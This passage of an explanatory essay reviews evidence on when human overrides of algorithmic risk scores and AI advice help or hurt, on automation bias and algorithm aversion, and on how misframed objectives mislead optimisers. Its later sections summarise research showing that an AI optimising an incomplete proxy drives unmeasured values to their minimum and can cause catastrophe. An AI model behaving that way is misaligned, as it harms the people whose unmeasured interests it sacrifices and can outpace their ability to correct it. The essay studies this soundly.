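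The people whose level changed were safer than average. About 15.0% of them had a new arrest within two years, compared with 18.9% of everyone in the study. Before the overrides, the levels separated them fairly well by risk. Afterwards, they did not:

| Risk level | New arrests, grouped by original level | New arrests, grouped by level after override |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| Low/moderate | 18.7% | 7.5% |
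| Moderate | 27.9% | 16.9% |
| High | 18.2% (only 33 people) | 16.9% |

When officers changed people's risk levels, the area under the curve (AUC), a standard measure of prediction, fell from 0.67 to 0.56 for those people. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who had a new arrest had a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5.

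Slightly more than half of these overrides followed a policy for a whole category of people, mostly those with convictions for sex offences. Officers moved 93% of the sex-offence group to the highest level, so the levels distinguished almost none of its members from one another, and the AUC fell to 0.51. Because a blanket policy is closer to a second rule than to a judgement about one person, the 13,228 overrides that officers made at their own discretion are a fairer test of individual judgement. For these, the AUC fell less, from 0.67 to 0.63.

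The officers' written reasons help explain the drop. More than half of the reasons for discretionary overrides were things the tool already measured, such as drug problems or criminal history, so officers were counting them twice. Other reasons had little to do with risk. For example, some officers raised a person's level because electronic monitoring or collecting fines would take more of their time.

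### Why a poor prediction can come before a good result

A study of parole in Georgia seems to contradict the federal one. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied people who left prison on parole between 2013 and 2015. An algorithm scored each person from 1 to 10 and used the score to recommend standard, high or specialised supervision. The researchers focused on 8,352 people whose scores were next to a boundary between two levels. Officers chose stricter supervision than the algorithm recommended for 1,254 of them and lighter supervision for 941.

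When officers overrode the algorithm to supervise people more strictly, the share with a new arrest within three years was 5 to 8 percentage points lower than when officers followed it, depending on which other differences the researchers adjusted for. Reoffending did not differ significantly when officers chose lighter supervision. With the fullest set of adjustments, the estimate is consistent with a rise of at most about 1 point, so officers may have saved time without much increase in reoffending.

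Both studies can be right because supervision can change the outcome that the score predicts. Suppose 100 people belong at the moderate level, and 30 of them would be arrested again under the usual supervision. Officers move all 100 to the high level, where 45% of the others are arrested again, and the extra supervision reduces the number arrested among these 100 from 30 to 22. The overrides prevented eight arrests, but they would look like mistakes in a check of predictive accuracy because the people moved up were arrested at less than half the rate of the others at the high level.

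Cohen and colleagues considered whether supervision had lowered the arrest rates in their data. They rejected the idea because the overall arrest rate for people with overrides was 15.0% under both the original and the changed supervision levels. But both figures count the same people and the same arrests, so they would be equal whatever effect supervision had. The researchers also matched these people with others who had similar scores, but then compared those at the same supervision level. Someone an officer moved up to a level will usually have a lower score than someone who started there, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of supervision either.

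The Georgia evidence has its own weakness, because Assamidanov and Powell's main analysis compares people whose supervision level an officer chose to raise with people whose level the officer left alone. Those who got stricter supervision were older and had fewer past arrests for drugs and property crime, though more for violence. The researchers adjusted for many such differences, but an officer may have noticed others that are not in the data. Comparing people with strict officers to people with lenient ones would help, since Assamidanov and Powell say that parole officers were assigned at random.

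Even if the extra supervision worked, the officers may not have chosen the right people for it, because it might have worked equally well for anybody near the boundary. To test the officers' judgement, a parole department could give the same number of extra places to people chosen by score, or by lot, and compare the number of new arrests.

### When the score itself was wrong

A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed a different kind of test. Workers on the county's child-protection hotline decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given most calls a score from 1 to 20, based on the risk that a child will be reported again or removed from home. If the removal score is 18 or more, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

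After the launch, the county discovered that the system had been miscalculating some inputs. Database searches that should have found an entry in a family's records sometimes returned a zero, so workers saw some scores that were too high or too low. Researchers could later calculate the correct scores and compare the workers' decisions with them, without having to know what happened to children whose cases nobody investigated.

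In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that the tool influenced the workers, whose decisions moved closer to its scores after the launch. But workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. In a later paper with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova report that workers correctly overrode the tool in most cases where the score was wrong. They were especially good at not dismissing calls that the tool had scored too low. However, they tended slightly to follow mistaken scores when overriding them required a supervisor's approval.

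The workers had a good chance of noticing these errors because they had heard the call and could open the same family records that the tool used. If the records showed a parent's convictions and the score was surprisingly low, the score was probably wrong. Fogliato and colleagues describe a study in which Maryland judges were less even-handed with faulty advice. The judges tended to discount sentencing recommendations that human error had made too harsh, but gave lighter sentences for violent offences when the recommendation was mistakenly low.

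The Allegheny result is good evidence that staff can catch a faulty calculation, but weaker evidence that they can improve on a tool that is working properly, which is what the bail study tested. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones, so the workers seldom had to deal with a large error.

### Hiring, medicine and shops

The evidence on overrides by company managers is mixed. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied managers who could hire against an algorithm's recommendation. Angelova and colleagues report that, in this study, managers who overrode the algorithm more often made worse hires overall. If the overrides had come from useful private information, these managers should have hired better people.

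They also cite two studies of doctors who departed from written guidelines, since doing so raises the same question as departing from a model. Abaluck and colleagues (2021) looked at treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and found that measurable differences in how patients respond did not justify most departures. Many doctors did no better than chance. Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication. If doctors depart from the guidelines when their own health is at stake, some departures may reflect expertise.

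The outcome is easier to measure in shops. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment in the automotive industry to see how letting merchants override a data-driven tool affected profits. According to Fogliato and colleagues, Kesavan and Kushwaha concluded that companies should reconsider the value of this freedom, though its effect may differ between groups of decisions. Such an experiment avoids much of the difficulty in the bail study because the company decides who can override the tool and can then compare profits.

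In another study of sales, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2019) examined the prices that a company quotes to individual business customers. Overrides could reduce performance overall, but people's prices could earn more than the algorithm's on unusual or complex orders, where people considered features that the data did not cover.

### The conditions in which overrides helped

Overrides helped when the extra facts were predictive and the person gave them about the right weight. Having the facts was not enough, since the better and weaker bail judges read the same reports. It was useful for a bail judge to consider a defendant's drug problems and mental illness, but not a missing telephone number or a violent case from the day before. It also helped that hotline workers could check the records behind the score. An officer who sees only a number has little chance of finding a wrong input.

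What happens after the override also matters. Closer supervision or drug treatment may do some good even when the person was chosen for a poor reason. Moving someone to a higher level and doing nothing more would only make the levels less accurate.

It is still hard to tell in advance whose overrides will help. Among the bail judges, neither years on the job nor how often they overrode predicted this. Their results in earlier cases were a better guide, but the researchers needed at least 100 cases in each half of a judge's record to measure how well earlier results predicted later ones.

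### How far the results depend on the target

These studies all evaluate overrides against some measure of a good result, usually the outcome that the model predicts. If that measure leaves out something important, a good override can count as a mistake.

The bail study can fairly judge decisions by misconduct alone, because the law in that city allows judges to consider only that risk. A judge who releases a slightly riskier man so that he can keep his job has gone beyond her legal task. Angelova and colleagues also checked whether judges were concentrating on the most serious kinds of misconduct. When they weighted each kind by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The less accurate judges were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness, since the more accurate judges also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release. The researchers note that their method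 would be harder to apply to sentencing, where the law lets judges pursue several aims.

Critics object that even bail decisions involve more than these measures capture. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* discusses another bail study, by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, that measures only whether people return to court. In the article, the data scientist Cathy O'Neil argues that algorithms answer simple questions and often leave more important ones unanswered, and that who should be in jail before trial is a philosophical and political question.

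The figures from the bail study show why her point matters. If 14.7% of all defendants would miss court or be arrested again, and 13.8% of those the algorithm would release, then only about a fifth of those it would detain would do so. By this rough estimate, the algorithm would jail about four harmless people for every one who would miss court or be arrested again. It would still make fewer mistakes than most of the judges. A comparison at a fixed release rate cannot settle whether anyone should be jailed on those odds, because that depends on the cut-off and the target.

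The federal results depend more heavily on the target, which was a new arrest for any offence. An officer might want to closely supervise a man convicted of a sex offence because another such crime would be terrible, even though it is unlikely. Raising the man's risk level for that reason would make the risk levels less accurate, but it would not be irrational. The officer would still need some reason to think that close supervision prevents such crimes. It would also be clearer to leave the risk level unchanged and set the man's supervision separately, so that nobody mistakes a worry about severity for a prediction.

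The score on the Allegheny hotline was meant to be considered along with other information, such as what the caller said and whether another investigation had just finished, so a worker could trust the score and still decide against it. Fogliato and colleagues cite a similar case from Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010), who studied supermarket managers who changed a computer's stock orders. The managers considered the cost of handling goods in the store, which the ordering system left out. Such a manager's orders would look worse than the computer's when judged only by the costs in the system's objective, even if they saved the store money.

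## Why do people accept bad recommendations and reject good ones?

Most of the bail judges rejected recommendations they would have done better to follow, while workers on the Allegheny hotline sometimes followed a mistaken score. Telling the judges to trust their model more, or the hotline workers to trust theirs less, can reduce one error but increase the other, because a general change in trust affects good and bad recommendations alike.

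Suppose a worker receives 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right. She can't tell the right ones from the wrong ones and accepts 90% of both kinds. She follows 72 right recommendations and rejects 2 wrong ones, making 74 correct decisions. After she is warned about computer errors in a course, she accepts only 70% of both kinds. She then rejects 6 wrong recommendations but follows only 56 right ones, so her total falls to 62. If only 20 of the 100 recommendations had been right, the same warning would have raised her total from 26 to 38.

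She needs appropriate reliance, which means following recommendations when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. Her acceptance rate is a poor measure of this. If she accepts 80 of the 100 recommendations, she may have accepted all 80 right ones, or 60 right ones and all 20 wrong ones.

### How researchers found the two errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, even when evidence against it is available. Early research on it concerned aviation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simplified flying task with reliable instruments, and gave some students an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid often missed events that it failed to announce. Some also followed its wrong instructions even when the instruments contradicted them.

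Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than the alternative, especially after seeing the algorithm make mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. People who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to bet on it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person.

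Other experiments found the opposite. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that people often give more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person. It also describes earlier work by Dijkstra and colleagues, whose participants agreed more with an argument about a logic problem when they thought it came from an "expert system" rather than a human. Dijkstra later found that this preference survived even after people saw the system make mistakes, which is hard to reconcile with the betting experiments. Logg and colleagues think such conflicts are unsurprising because the studies cover so many kinds of decision and advice. Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice are not fixed traits of people who work with computers, and the same person can do both within an hour.

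### Doctors with an AI that got steadily worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) recruited 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The researchers described the system as 96% accurate in testing, but they had edited its recommendations by hand. Nine of the first ten recommendations were right, six of the next ten, five of the third ten, and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, which gave participants a second chance to notice that something was wrong.

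With the first ten sounds, the physicians were right 81% of the time. They would have scored 90% by following every recommendation, so they must have rejected some good advice. A typical physician rejected about one of the nine correct recommendations if she never caught the wrong one, and about two if she always caught it.

Every recommendation for the last ten sounds was wrong, and the physicians' accuracy had fallen to 58%. The other 42% of their answers matched the wrong recommendation. The sounds themselves do not explain the drop, because half of the physicians had to classify each sound before they saw the recommendation, and the accuracy of these first answers did not fall significantly over the session. From the second set of ten sounds onwards, physicians were less accurate with the advice than without it.

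Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for human oversight. The person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. While the AI performed well, the physicians failed the first standard. After it deteriorated, they met the first standard by correcting some of its mistakes, but they failed the second. A hospital that checked only whether its physicians improved on the AI would have been satisfied with them only while the AI was doing harm.

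One popular remedy, known as cognitive forcing, is to make people commit to an answer before they see the advice, so that they look at the evidence properly and treat the advice as a second opinion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reported that this can reduce overreliance on AI, but it did not help in the heart-sound trial. When every recommendation was wrong, the physicians who had answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation straight away. With only 24 people in each group, that gap could well be chance, so the trial is better evidence that cognitive forcing failed to help than that it did harm.

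Physicians who had already reached a view still deferred to the AI, and their ratings of confidence and trust suggest why. Their confidence in their own first answers fell before their trust in the AI did, although those answers were as accurate as before. Over the whole session, average trust fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Afterwards, 6 of the 48 physicians mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to doubt themselves when they should have doubted the AI.

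Giving way was not foolish at the start. Imagine a physician who is right 80% of the time, with an AI that is right 96% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. When they disagree about a sound, one of them must be wrong, and the odds are:

AI right : physician right = (0.96 × 0.20) : (0.04 × 0.80) = 6 : 1

If the physician has nothing else to go on, she should defer to the AI in any single disagreement. But the frequency of their disagreements should have alarmed her. With these figures, she and the AI would differ on about 2 sounds in 10, but if the AI is always wrong, they will differ on 8 in 10. A hospital that counts disagreements can notice this pattern, which a physician will miss if she considers each sound separately.

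The trial is a limited guide to clinical practice. The physicians had no patient in front of them and little other information, and real faults are usually less drastic than a fall to zero. Tiredness may also explain part of the decline, because everyone heard the four sets in the same order, but the steady first answers count against this.

Qazi and colleagues ran a similar test with a language model. They gave two groups of physicians its diagnostic advice, but planted errors in some of the cases for one group. That group did worse than the other, which they presented as automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that the trial shows the effect of wrong information in general. A wrong note from a colleague or a wrong laboratory result may mislead a physician just as badly.

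The objection is a good one, and it also applies to the heart-sound trial. To show that people defer to machines specifically, researchers need a comparison group that gets the same wrong advice from a human source, as in Dijkstra's experiments with logic problems. The distinction matters because the two problems need different remedies. Warning physicians about AI may help if they are too impressed by it, but if any plausible wrong statement misleads them, they need a way to check the statement, whatever its source.

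### Averaging by a fixed weight

A person can also make both errors without any strong feeling about algorithms, simply through the way they combine two numbers. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, studied people who make a prediction of their own, look at the algorithm's and settle on something in between. The final figure is a weighted average:

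final prediction = *w* × own prediction + (1 − *w*) × algorithm's prediction

Averaging is fine in itself, but people tend to use much the same weight, *w*, every time, whether or not they have information the algorithm lacks. Balakrishnan and colleagues call this naïve advice-weighting.

For example, a shop's algorithm predicts that it will sell 100 kettles and 100 umbrellas next month. The manager predicts 140 of each. His figure for kettles comes from a vague memory of one busy month. His figure for umbrellas is higher because a school has just telephoned to order 40, on top of normal sales, and the algorithm has no record of the call. The best predictions are therefore 100 kettles and 140 umbrellas. If he splits the difference, he will order 120 of each:

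| Weight on his own prediction | Order for each product | Kettles too many | Umbrellas too few |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 110 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.50 | 120 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 130 | 30 | 10 |

He has relied on the algorithm too little for kettles and too much for umbrellas. Telling him to trust it more or less moves him up or down the table, but his two errors add up to 40 in every row. He can remove both errors only by using a different weight for each product, 0 for kettles and 1 for umbrellas.

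In an online experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues gave people an algorithm's predictions and asked them to predict demand for 20 products. Participants tended to give the algorithm's predictions a constant weight, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

The researchers then tested two remedies. Showing people which features the algorithm used, but not how it worked, reduced error by 25%, presumably because people could see which of their facts were new to the algorithm. The second remedy steered people away from averaging two predictions and towards adjusting the algorithm's figure using only their private information. It reduced error by 34%. Under this procedure, the shop manager would start from 100 and ask what he knows that the algorithm does not. He knows nothing extra about kettles, so he leaves that figure alone, but he knows about the school's umbrella order, so he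 adds 40 for umbrellas.

This procedure also tests a reason better than asking the manager how confident he is. He may feel equally sure of both predictions even though he can name a fact behind only one. The procedure works less well when the fact is as vague as Jones's hidden fear, because nobody can say how much to adjust the figure.

Professionals make related mistakes. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) reproduces the summary of a study by the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, in which radiologists with AI assistance gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own. They also failed to allow for the overlap between the two, which is the correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues modelled. So a radiologist may dismiss the AI too readily when it disagrees with her, and be too sure of herself when it agrees. Agarwal and colleagues concluded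 that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, each case should usually go to either a radiologist or the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

### Never finding out who was right

People may not learn from experience how much weight to give a machine's recommendations. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) show mathematically why. In their model, a machine advises a doctor on whether to take a biopsy, a tissue sample that shows whether a patient has cancer. She adjusts her opinion of the machine as results come in, but she gets a result only if she takes the sample.

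| Machine's advice | Doctor's decision | Does she find out whether the machine was right? |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | Biopsy | Yes |
| Biopsy | No biopsy | No |
| No biopsy | Biopsy | Yes |
| No biopsy | No biopsy | No |

The case in the second row hinders her learning the most. Cases in which the doctor and the machine agree do little to show which is better, because both are right or both are wrong. She needs to see how their disagreements turn out, but when she overrules the machine's advice to take a biopsy, she doesn't get the result that would have shown which of them was right.

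A simplified example shows how an opinion can get stuck. The doctor starts out thinking that the machine is equally likely to be good, so that 60% of the biopsies it recommends find cancer, or poor, so that only 30% do. She follows its advice twice, and neither biopsy finds cancer. The chance of an empty result is 40% with a good machine and 70% with a poor one, so after two of them her estimate of the chance that the machine is good falls from 50% to about 25%. If she now overrules it whenever it recommends a biopsy she would not have taken herself, she gets no further results from those disagreements. With a good machine, the first two biopsies will both be empty 16% of the time, so about one in six doctors using one would start out this way through bad luck alone.

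De Véricourt and Gurkan find that, under certain conditions, the doctor in their model never learns whether the machine is better than she is. She never ignores it completely, but she keeps overruling it regularly and indefinitely. She may also come to believe it is better when it is not. For example, if the machine misses cancers and she follows its advice to leave patients alone, she will not see the cancers it missed.

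Regular overrides are therefore poor evidence of algorithm aversion. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023), in which the two researchers explain their work, argues that people who seem to mistrust machines may have no prejudice and may be updating their opinions sensibly from lopsided evidence. A lecture on the merits of algorithms would not correct this, because it would not supply the missing results.

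The model is mathematical and does not measure how often real doctors get stuck. In practice, many missed cancers are found later, so feedback is often late rather than absent, although it may reach a different doctor. According to ESMT Berlin, Gurkan recommends learning from the machine continually, not just selectively. But no patient should have a needless biopsy to help a doctor judge the machine more fairly. If a clinic can follow up on patients it decided not to test, it can recover some of the missing results more safely.

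### Experts whom the scores hardly moved

The heart-sound trial suggests that advice with an official accuracy figure can lead experts to abandon their own correct judgement. In two studies of real decisions, however, experts barely responded to scores.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at a selective American university during its 2022 admissions round. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each of 19,545 applications, based on the applicant's predicted chance of admission. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which of their two models supplied the score. The models were about equally accurate, but one was trained on one year of past decisions and the other on two. That small difference was enough to give 73.2% of applicants different scores, and among those applicants the average gap was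 about two points.

An applicant could thus get a 7 or a 5 depending only on which model the university used. Chance seems not to have decided who got in, as it would have if the officers had relied heavily on the scores. Among applicants whose two scores differed, showing the higher one raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. Larger gaps between the scores did not produce consistently larger effects.

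The result is less conclusive than the size of the experiment suggests, because the university admitted only about 4% of the applicants with conflicting scores. The margin of error allows for a true effect of up to about 1.1 percentage points, which would raise an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter.

The experiment also doesn't show that the officers relied on the scores appropriately. Lee and colleagues deliberately did not assess whether any decision was right, because a university wants many things from a new class and no single outcome measures them all. An officer who never looked at the scores would also have been unaffected by arbitrary differences between them, but would have missed any useful information in them. The officers had good reasons not to give a difference of a point or two much weight. The university had introduced the scores as a rough guide to which files deserved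 attention, and the officers could read recommendation letters that the models had not used.

Lee and colleagues describe research by Stevenson and Doleac on judges in Virginia who used risk scores in sentencing. Higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but the judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less over time.

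*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines what experts said to one another about a score, which neither of the previous two studies recorded. It uses transcripts of child-protection teams in Douglas County, Colorado, discussing 207 reports of possible abuse or neglect. For a random subset of the reports, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would be removed from home within two years. The teams discussed each report before looking at any score.

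Eiermann and colleagues never saw a team of caseworkers question a score that matched its decision. When the score did not match, the caseworkers looked for reasons it might be wrong. They said it relied too much on a family's history, gave too much weight to one factor such as a parent's drinking, or missed the context. They seldom reconsidered their own decision. A high score changed the outcome in only two cases, and in both the team had planned to take no further action.

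Some of their reasons were sound. The score did not use the new report, so a caseworker who read in it that a child had been hurt had information the tool lacked. Others were based on a mistake about the tool's inputs. Caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the tool had no data on criminal records. A caseworker who thinks the score already accounts for a conviction will give the conviction too little weight. A list of the inputs might clear up this kind of confusion.

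The teams also found little use for scores in the middle of the range. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me", and a team that could not decide about a family got no help from an 8. The screen also showed how often children with each score were later removed from home. The rate was under 5% for scores below 9 and 35% for a score of 20, so the undecided team could have concluded from the 8 that removal was unlikely. But caseworkers never discussed these percentages. They wanted a yes or a no, so they ignored the score in close cases, where it was most likely to improve a decision.

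Like half of the physicians in the heart-sound study, the caseworkers formed a view before they saw the machine's. The physicians then deferred to the machine too often and the caseworkers hardly ever did, so answering first does not by itself produce the right amount of trust. Several differences between the studies could explain this. The physicians worked alone and had heard that their system was 96% accurate. The caseworkers had just reached agreement as a group and regarded their tool as experimental. They also knew that researchers were filming them, and the study took place in one county soon after the tool arrived.

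It is harder to say whether the caseworkers were wrong. Eiermann and colleagues found no significant link between the scores and the teams' decisions in Douglas County, and took this as a sign that the scores had not led the teams to reconsider. The admissions officers' decisions did match their scores, but the scores seem to have had little influence on them, because officers and models valued similar things in an applicant. The Douglas County tool predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years, while the teams had to decide whether the current report called for an investigation. A team that closes a case with a score of 19 may be ignoring good advice about the child's future, or it may have noticed that the score doesn't predict whether the report needs investigating.

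## How can a model give the best answer to the wrong problem?

The Douglas County score could be right about a child's next two years and still be little help to a team deciding whether to investigate one report. Optimisers can also solve the wrong problem, and the fault is easier to see in them because anyone can check by hand that the answer is the best one available.

Suppose a home-care service has 100 staff hours a week. A visit to a client in town takes one hour, and a visit to a client in the countryside takes two because of the drive. If *u* is the number of urban visits and *r* the number of rural visits, every plan must meet this constraint:

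*u* + 2*r* ≤ 100

The manager asks for as many visits as possible, so the objective is *u* + *r*. The optimiser returns 100 urban visits and 0 rural ones. This is correct because replacing a rural visit with two urban ones takes the same two hours and adds one visit to the total.

The manager can't accept a plan that abandons every rural client, so she requires at least 20 rural visits. These take 40 hours, and the other 60 hours go to 60 urban visits, for a total of 80 visits.

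She could instead set no minimum and change the objective to √*u* + √*r*, so that each extra visit of one kind adds fewer points than the one before. The first rural visit adds 1 point, while the hundredth urban visit adds only 0.05. The best plan in whole visits is now 66 urban and 17 rural. Another rural visit would add 0.120 points, but giving up two urban visits to make time would lose 0.124.

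| Plan | Total visits | At least 20 rural? | √*u* + √*r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 urban, 0 rural | 100 | No | 10.00 |
| 60 urban, 20 rural | 80 | Yes | 12.22 |
| 66 urban, 17 rural | 83 | No | 12.25 |

Each of the three plans is the best possible answer to its own problem, but not to either of the other two. A faster computer or a better algorithm would have returned the same plans.

Logarithms would also have been a reasonable choice in place of the square root. The optimiser would then have split the hours equally, giving 50 urban and 25 rural visits. Records of clients and driving times can't show which formula is right, because the formula expresses how much the manager thinks a rural visit matters.

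### Why the answer goes to an extreme

A person told to fit in more visits would probably have trimmed the rural rounds but stopped well before abolishing them. An optimiser keeps making changes as long as they improve the objective, and in the home-care problem, replacing a rural visit improves it every time. The size of the disadvantage hardly matters, since the best plan would still contain no rural visits even if each took one hour and one minute.

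A rural visit earns the same credit as an urban one but takes an extra hour. An optimiser cuts anything that uses resources without earning credit, unless a constraint prevents it. If the manager requires at least 20 rural visits, she gets exactly 20, because a twenty-first would lower the total credit.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves how general this problem is. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and more of each is always better. Resources are limited, so eventually no attribute can rise unless another falls. Each attribute also has a minimum. The person can't list everything that matters, so the machine gets a proxy objective that counts only some of the attributes. It then improves the proxy as far as possible, by any method.

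The home-care service fits this model if the manager values two attributes, the total number of visits and the number that are rural. Every visit takes an hour and every rural visit takes one hour more, so the constraint becomes:

total visits + rural visits ≤ 100

Her original objective counts only total visits. According to the first theorem, if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its minimum. The proof uses the same swap as before. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a counted attribute. This would increase the score, so the state would not be final.

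This result may be harmless if the person cares little about what was lost. The second theorem gives two conditions that together lead to serious harm. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This happens, for example, when each further gain in revenue is worth less than the last but requires giving up at least as much of everything else. The second is that an attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough. If both hold, optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually push the person's welfare below any given level. In the home-care example the loss is limited, because the service cannot make fewer than zero rural visits.

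Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content online. Its designers want a high sum of four quantities: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of these quantities can add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because well-being is very hard to measure.

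Suppose that none of the four can fall below zero, and that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, with diversity and well-being at 7 each. If the system treats the attributes in each pair alike, it passes through these stages:

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | What the designers value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
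| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first, optimising the proxy also raises the total the designers care about, so they could run the system for months and conclude that the proxy works. Beyond the second row, the proxy score keeps rising while the total falls. The last gain of 0.14 in the proxy score comes with a drop of nearly 2 points in the total.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* connects this theorem with an older argument by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that optimising a slightly altered description of human values could produce a world without value. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about very capable systems, but also proves that optimising even a crude proxy can improve on the present if the system's capabilities are limited enough. A service with a weak optimiser may therefore benefit from a misframed objective for years,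 then be harmed by the same objective when it buys a stronger optimiser.

### The remedies in the model, and what they require

One remedy is to hold the missing attributes fixed. If the service now makes 25 rural visits and the optimiser cannot change that number, any gain in total visits is a real gain. But someone who has forgotten an attribute won't know to protect it. Researchers have instead tried to limit how much a system changes the world overall, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do reliably.

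Another remedy is to let the person revise the proxy at regular intervals. This fails in the worst case, where the machine destroys a great deal of something valuable for a trivial gain before anyone can react. The only safe choice in that case is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the machine wastes nothing, so it lowers an attribute the proxy omits only to raise one the proxy includes.

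The person can then make steady progress by counting whichever attributes are currently worth most for the resources they use, letting the system take a small step, and choosing again. In the content example, the designers were right to count only revenue and engagement until all four attributes reached 5, but wrong to keep the same proxy after that.

The model reaches the best possible state when both remedies are combined. At each step, the machine may trade only between the attribute worth most for its resources and the one worth least, while everything else stays fixed. This result requires the assumptions behind both remedies, and a person who always knows how much each attribute matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave limits on human rationality, and disagreement between several people, to later work.

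Revising the proxy also works only if the system changes things slowly enough for people to respond. A manager who reads a new roster each week has a fair chance of noticing that rural visits are falling. A system that reorders millions of people's news every few minutes may do much of its damage between reviews.

### Ways to misframe a problem

Leaving an attribute out of an objective is only one way to misframe a problem. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, catalogue the choices that people make before and while they build a predictive model, using bail and lending as their main cases. Most of these examples draw on that catalogue:

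| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Poor proxy | A court cares about new crimes, but its model predicts new arrests, which also depend on whom the police choose to stop. |
| Missing objective | A bail tool considers crime and missed hearings, but not whether the defendant has children to look after. |
| Missing constraint | The home-care plan has no minimum number of rural visits. |
| Too few options | A judge can choose release, bail or jail, but not a text reminder or a lift to court. |
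| People left out of the count | A lender checks that it treats applicants fairly, but ignores the people whom its screening discouraged from applying. |
| Prediction in place of a causal effect | A court predicts who will miss a hearing when it needs to know whose attendance a reminder would change. |

Better data will not fix most of these faults. Even if a model predicted perfectly who would miss court, a judge who could not send reminders would still have to jail those people or let them miss their hearings. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar point about mathematical tests of fairness, which can assess how a system distributes decisions but not whether any of the available decisions is acceptable.

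It can be hard to tell whether a problem lacks an objective or a constraint, and the two can lead to very different plans. Suppose a bridge closes and each rural visit now takes four hours. The requirement of 20 rural visits would use 80 hours and leave time for only 20 urban visits, so the total would fall to 40. The square-root objective would instead give 80 urban and 5 rural visits. The constraint keeps all 20 rural visits however long each one takes, while the objective reduces their number as they take longer. A service with a legal duty to make the 20 visits needs the constraint, but if 19 would be almost as good as 20, an objective describes its aims better.

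One system can have several of these faults, as public disputes over school timetables in Boston, health-care priorities, school grades and liver transplants have shown.

### When relying on a measure breaks it

In the home-care example, the count of visits stays accurate however much it is optimised. But a proxy can also stop tracking what people care about because they have started to rely on it. The British economist Charles Goodhart saw this happen as an adviser at the Bank of England.

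In 1970, Goodhart and his colleagues at the Bank of England found what looked like a stable link between the amount of money in the economy, incomes and interest rates. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the Bank used this finding as one argument for ending direct limits on bank lending, since interest rates alone should control the money supply. The limits ended in 1971. In 1972 and 1973, broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than the link predicted.

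Goodhart thinks the new freedom itself was much of the cause, though critics blamed lax policy. Banks competed so hard for large deposits that some customers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it again. This raised the measured amount of money without giving anyone more to spend. A narrower measure kept to its old pattern. Similar links failed in most developed countries at about that time, and the measure the central bank had chosen as its guide almost always failed worst.

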